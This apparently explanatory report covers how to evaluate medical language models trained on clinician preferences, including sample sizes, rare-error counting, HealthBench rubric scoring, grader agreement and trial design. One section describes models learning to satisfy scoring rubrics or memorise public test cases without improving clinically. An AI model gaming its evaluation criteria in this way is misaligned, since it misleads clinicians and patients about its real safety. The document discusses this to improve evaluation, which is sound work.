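Held-out accuracy takes almost no extra work to measure once a group has its labels, but it only tests whether the model ranks answers correctly. In the earlier route-finding experiment, a model ranked valid routes above invalid ones almost perfectly but couldn't write a single valid one. Clinicians therefore need to judge new answers from the trained model.

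The most informative comparison is with the same model before preference training. If the trained model outperforms a commercial chatbot, any difference between the two systems could be the reason.

Judges also shouldn't be able to guess which model wrote an answer. In *Cancer-Myth* (2025), three cancer physicians rated answers that three language models and medical social workers wrote to 25 patients' questions. The researchers prompted the models to match the length of the social workers' answers, which averaged 237 words, and removed phrases such as "As an AI chatbot". The physicians also rated 648 paragraphs of advice separately, so they could identify a bad paragraph in an answer they otherwise liked. If preference training has made a model wordy, matching lengths hides that fault, so a group that does this should also report the original lengths.

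The number of comparisons depends on how small a difference the group wants to detect. For a true win rate p, a two-sided 5% test with 80% power needs about

n = [1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))]² / (p − 0.5)²

| True win rate | Independent comparisons needed, not counting ties |
|---|---|
| 52% | 4,900 |
| 55% | 780 |
| 60% | 190 |
| 70% | 47 |

If a fifth of comparisons end in ties, detecting a 55% win rate takes about 980 comparisons in total.

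These figures are valid only if every comparison is independent, which isn't true when one clinician judges many pairs. The two specialists in the infertility study, for example, favoured the SFT model to very different degrees. If m comparisons by the same clinician have a correlation of ρ, they are equivalent to m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of only 0.05, 780 judgements are equivalent to about 160 independent ones if ten pharmacists judge 78 pairs each, and to about 540 if 78 pharmacists judge ten pairs each. It is therefore better to divide the comparisons among many clinicians.

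A larger sample doesn't correct a preference that all the judges share. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Brings Improved Health Responses To Free ChatGPT* describes a comparison in which a panel of physicians reviewed 3,500 responses and rated GPT-5.5 Instant's answers above those written by other physicians, including for accuracy and completeness. OpenAI ran the test itself and had not published it for outside review. Even perfect blinding would not rule out that the panel overlooked the same mistakes in both sets of answers, or simply liked more detail.

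### Why a win rate says little about rare harm

Suppose a trained model would win 56% of comparisons, except that 1% of its answers now contain a dangerous mistake and always lose. Its win rate falls to 55.4%. A comparison of ordinary size could not detect this drop, and the model would still appear to be an improvement.

Counting serious errors is more direct, but it takes many answers. If reviewers find none in 300 answers, the true rate could still be about 1%, because a model with that error rate has a 5% chance of producing 300 answers without a serious error (0.99³⁰⁰). To rule out a rate above about 0.1% with the same confidence, reviewers would need to find no serious errors in about 3,000 answers. Showing that training has halved the rate from 2% to 1%, with the same power as above, would take about 2,300 answers from each model.

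A model with a high score can also make a fair number of mistakes. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*, doctors tested ChatGPT for Clinicians in 6,924 conversations before its launch and rated 99.6% of responses safe and accurate. If they rated one response per conversation, about 28 failed. At the same rate, a hospital system that answered 1,000 questions a day would give about four unsafe or inaccurate answers, plus any that the doctors didn't notice.

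*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) counts errors more systematically. It uses 100 real cases in which a doctor had written to a specialist for advice, and physicians made ten variants of each. Specialists rated 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, for benefit and harm, with three ratings per action. A model loses marks for recommending a harmful action or leaving out a necessary one, and loses more for severe errors.

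Twenty language models and four clinical tools that look up medical sources gave answers that could cause severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, which comparing two answers may not reveal if both leave out the same thing.

The models also did worse on variants whose changed details shouldn't have affected the advice. A group can test for this by asking its model several versions of the warfarin question, with different irrelevant details about the patient's job or family. Variants of the same case aren't independent, however, so 1,100 tasks based on 100 cases give much less certainty about rare errors than 1,100 unrelated tasks would.

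A hospital can find dangerous mistakes faster by testing the model on risky questions, such as 300 about drugs that interact with warfarin. The resulting error rate applies only to questions of that kind, but mistakes on those questions matter most.

### How HealthBench scores an answer

OpenAI's HealthBench, the test used for ClinAlign, consists of 5,000 health conversations, most of them generated by language models. According to *Medmarks* (2026), 262 physicians from 60 countries and 26 specialties wrote 48,562 criteria for judging the answers. A typical conversation has 11 criteria, each worth between −10 and +10 points, and a language model checks which ones an answer meets.

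Points for one criterion can make up for a failure on another. The invented criteria below are for a patient on warfarin who asks how to treat a headache.

| Criterion | Points | Answer 1 | Answer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns that ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding | +8 | Yes | Yes |
| Advises asking the prescriber | +5 | Yes | Yes |
| Suggests paracetamol | +4 | Yes | No |
| Lists signs of bleeding that need urgent care | +3 | Yes | No |
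| Gives a dose of paracetamol above the safe limit | −6 | Yes | No |
| Total | | 14 | 13 |

Answer 1 scores higher despite the overdose. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese test with 30 criteria per case, instead gives no credit to an answer that meets fewer than ten of them. This penalises very incomplete answers, but an answer can meet ten criteria and still miss the most important ones. For a safety test, it is simpler to report dangerous errors separately and never let points earned elsewhere offset them.

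HealthBench has two subsets. Hard contains 1,000 difficult conversations. Consensus contains 3,671 conversations and uses only 34 criteria. Several physicians validated these criteria, which cover critical behaviour such as sending a patient to emergency care.

Physicians often disagree about whether an answer meets these 34 criteria. In the data that Borgohain and Mariathas analysed, physicians agreed in 77.5% of cases, but 77% of their judgements were "met". Chance would therefore produce agreement of about 65%, and kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be only about 0.36. Disagreement was highest on whether an answer sought missing context (30.0%) and lowest on whether it expressed uncertainty properly (19.2%). It was 25.8% on emergency referrals, where a wrong decision could do the most harm.

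The causes of the disagreement are hard to identify. Missing information accounts for a little of it, but no two specialties differed significantly. Criteria that called for a value judgement caused slightly more disagreement than factual ones, though the type of criterion explained only about 1% of the variation.

The automatic grader, GPT-4.1, agrees with physicians about as well as they agree with one another. Its macro F1, which gives equal weight to "met" and "not met", was 0.709, compared with 0.57 to 0.73 between physicians, depending on the theme. Borgohain and Mariathas argue that disagreement among physicians limits the grader's score more than any fault in the grader does. That is plausible, but similar overall agreement doesn't rule out a consistent bias, such as giving credit for a vague sentence that most physicians would reject.

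### Current scores and the newer test

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives these scores out of 100, adjusted for length. HealthBench Professional is a newer test of tasks that clinicians bring to a model.

| | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 56.5 | 57.0 | 58.3 |
| HealthBench Hard | 31.5 | 33.1 | 36.6 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 95.6 | 95.5 | 95.5 |
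| HealthBench Professional | 51.8 | 60.5 | 64.7 |

The adjustment is necessary because longer answers have more chances to meet positive criteria. An answer of 2,000 characters keeps its original score. On HealthBench Hard, each additional 500 characters lowers the score by 3.92 points, which is more than GPT-6 Astra's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol. Shorter answers gain points at the same rate. On the main HealthBench test, GPT-5.5 scored higher than Astra before the adjustment, 58.4 to 56.9, and lower after it. A group that tests a DPO model on HealthBench should report both the adjusted and unadjusted scores, since preference training often makes answers longer.

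OpenAI believes that the strongest models are close to HealthBench's noise ceiling, beyond which differences in score would mostly be random. It recommends HealthBench Professional instead, where scores are still rising. Doctors wrote its conversations, about a third of them in deliberate attempts to find the models' weaknesses.

The Decoder reports that physicians scored 43.7 on HealthBench Professional, even with unlimited time and web access, while GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians scored 59.0. The physicians may have given worse advice, or they may have left out points that a colleague wouldn't need but that earn marks under the scoring criteria. It isn't possible to tell from the scores which explanation is right. OpenAI also built both the test and the leading model.

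### When training and testing use the same kind of rubric

A model trained on rubrics may learn to satisfy them without becoming better at medicine. Lyu and colleagues demonstrated the simplest form of this problem before they built ClinAlign. They divided HealthBench into 3,000 training questions and 2,000 test questions. GPT-5.1 wrote three answers to each training question while able to see the criteria, and the researchers trained a small model to imitate those answers. The small model's score rose from 41.3% to about 52% on the training questions but did not improve lastingly on the test questions.

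Testing on held-out questions exposes this kind of memorising. Keeping those questions secret is safer still, because developers can't train on them by accident. In the NOHARM project, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues had two models memorise the public cases. Both models scored almost perfectly on the public cases and much lower on the private ones.

Testing a model on new questions can still overstate its clinical ability if the training and test rubrics reward the same habits. ClinAlign's training questions came from outside HealthBench, but its principles sort questions into those with enough information, those where more information would help, and those where uncertainty would remain even with more information. HealthBench labels its conversations in nearly the same way, and both projects use a language model to check answers against a checklist. ClinAlign's 30-billion-parameter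 model scored 33.4 on HealthBench Hard, close to GPT-6 Astra's 34.2 before length adjustment, although the two teams ran the test separately. The smaller model may have become very good at satisfying such checklists without matching Astra's medical judgement.

The overlap isn't always a fault. If two groups of physicians independently require a warning about bleeding, a model that learns to give one has improved. To find out how much of a gain is real, researchers can use a different kind of test, such as having clinicians compare answers without seeing any rubric or having specialists look for errors that no criterion mentions.

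Evaluating a model trained with DPO on clinician labels can be circular in the same way. If pharmacists at one hospital provide the training labels and their colleagues judge the result, a high win rate may reflect local habits. Judges from another hospital would make the test stronger.

### Do clinicians prefer correct answers?

Critics of clinician labels argue that clinicians reward answers for being fluent, detailed or familiar, and may miss that they are wrong. Two studies give this some support. In MedArena, Wu, Wu and colleagues found that clinicians mentioned depth and detail more often than accuracy. In *The Persona Paradox*, clinicians preferred answers from models told to act as medical professionals, and were less confident when judging reasoning than when judging safety. Neither result proves that clinicians chose wrong answers, because a detailed or professional answer may also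 be more accurate.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) provides more direct evidence. Physicians answered questions alone and then with a language model's advice. When a physician was right and the model was wrong, the physician resisted the wrong advice 64.6% of the time. The rate was 35% when the physician thought at least one of the model's cited sources supported the wrong answer, and 92% when the physician thought none did.

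An apparently supportive citation may therefore persuade physicians to abandon a correct answer. But the researchers didn't assign supportive citations at random. Physicians who already found the advice convincing may have read its sources more generously, so the citations' own effect could be smaller than it appears. The confidence interval for the overall 64.6% is also wide, from 51% to 78%.

The advice helped overall, with nearly five changes from wrong to right for every change from right to wrong. This was largely because the model gave correct answers to physicians who were wrong more often than it gave wrong answers to physicians who were right. If a weaker model did both equally often, and physicians accepted its advice at the same rates, there would be fewer than two helpful changes for each harmful one.

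Defenders of clinician labels reply that experts notice problems that exam scores miss. According to *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025), clinicians criticised the reasoning and scientific grounding of Google's Med-PaLM despite its strong scores on automated tests. The NOHARM results also support this reply. Specialists identified the necessary actions, and most of the severe errors were omissions. An exam question supplies the options, so it can't show that a model would have failed to order an urgent test.

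Both sides can be right because the clinicians were doing different tasks. NOHARM's specialists rated one action at a time, whereas clinicians on MedArena chose between two long answers. Clinicians' answers to a specific question are therefore better evidence of correctness than their overall preferences, especially when a confident style or a list of references makes checking seem unnecessary.

A group can measure this weakness in its own judges before training. It could prepare 200 pairs in which one answer is correct but plainly written, and the other is polished, cites sources and contains a serious error. If clinicians choose the wrong answer in 20% of pairs, the margin of error is about ±5.5 percentage points. Repeating the test with the styles reversed would show how many of those mistakes came from the polish. The group should mix these pairs with ordinary ones so that the judges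 don't look for planted errors.

### Use in real work

A model can help clinicians less than its own score suggests. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues also ran a randomised study of 101 generalist physicians in the US. Each physician wrote plans for six NOHARM cases: two without AI, two with GPT-5.4 and two with any resources they liked. Physicians did better when they had access to AI, but still scored lower than leading models did alone. They often left out useful recommendations that GPT-5.4 had made.

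Each physician worked under all three conditions, so differences in skill between physicians had little effect on the result. However, the cases were on paper, and physicians in a clinic also have to deal with interruptions, incomplete records and patients who disagree with them.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) studied an AI tool at Penda Health, a group of clinics in Nairobi. With an early version, clinicians could click a button during a visit to get feedback on their notes or treatment plan. The clinics kept the notes from before the feedback, the feedback and the final notes. Such records show whether clinicians changed their plans, but not whether the changes were right. Clinicians who ask for help may also be seeing harder cases than those who don't. Penda noticed some improvement in care after the feedback, but showing that the tool was responsible requires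 a comparison group.

For the warfarin question, a hospital could randomly assign clinics to use the model with or without preference training, then count how often patients on warfarin are prescribed an NSAID. Detecting a fall from 10% to 8% would take about 3,200 patients in each group, and more if patients at the same clinic tend to receive similar treatment. This measure would miss ibuprofen that patients buy themselves.

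### Patient outcomes

Bleeding is a more important outcome than prescribing, but it is much rarer. If 3% of patients have a major bleed within a year and using the better model prevents a tenth of these bleeds, a trial would need about 48,000 patients in each group. Few hospitals could run a trial that large, so most will have to rely on changes in treatment that other research has linked to patients' health.

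To show that training on clinicians' preferences improves patients' outcomes, a trial should also give both groups the same system, with that training as the only difference. If the trial instead compares patients who have a new chatbot with patients who don't, any benefit may come from the original model, its search tool or easier access to advice.

### Comparing DPO and RLHF on the same labels

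Neither Liu and colleagues' infertility study nor ClinAlign shows whether DPO or RLHF makes better use of clinicians' labels. The infertility study compared DPO with GRPO using decisions recorded in patients' charts, and ClinAlign did not include a DPO model.

A fair test would start both methods from the same SFT model and the same clinician-labelled pairs, and spend equal effort tuning each. Clinicians who hadn't provided labels would then compare the two models' answers. At three minutes per comparison and $100 an hour, 780 comparisons would cost about $3,900. Checking 2,300 answers from each model for serious errors would cost about $23,000 at the same pace.
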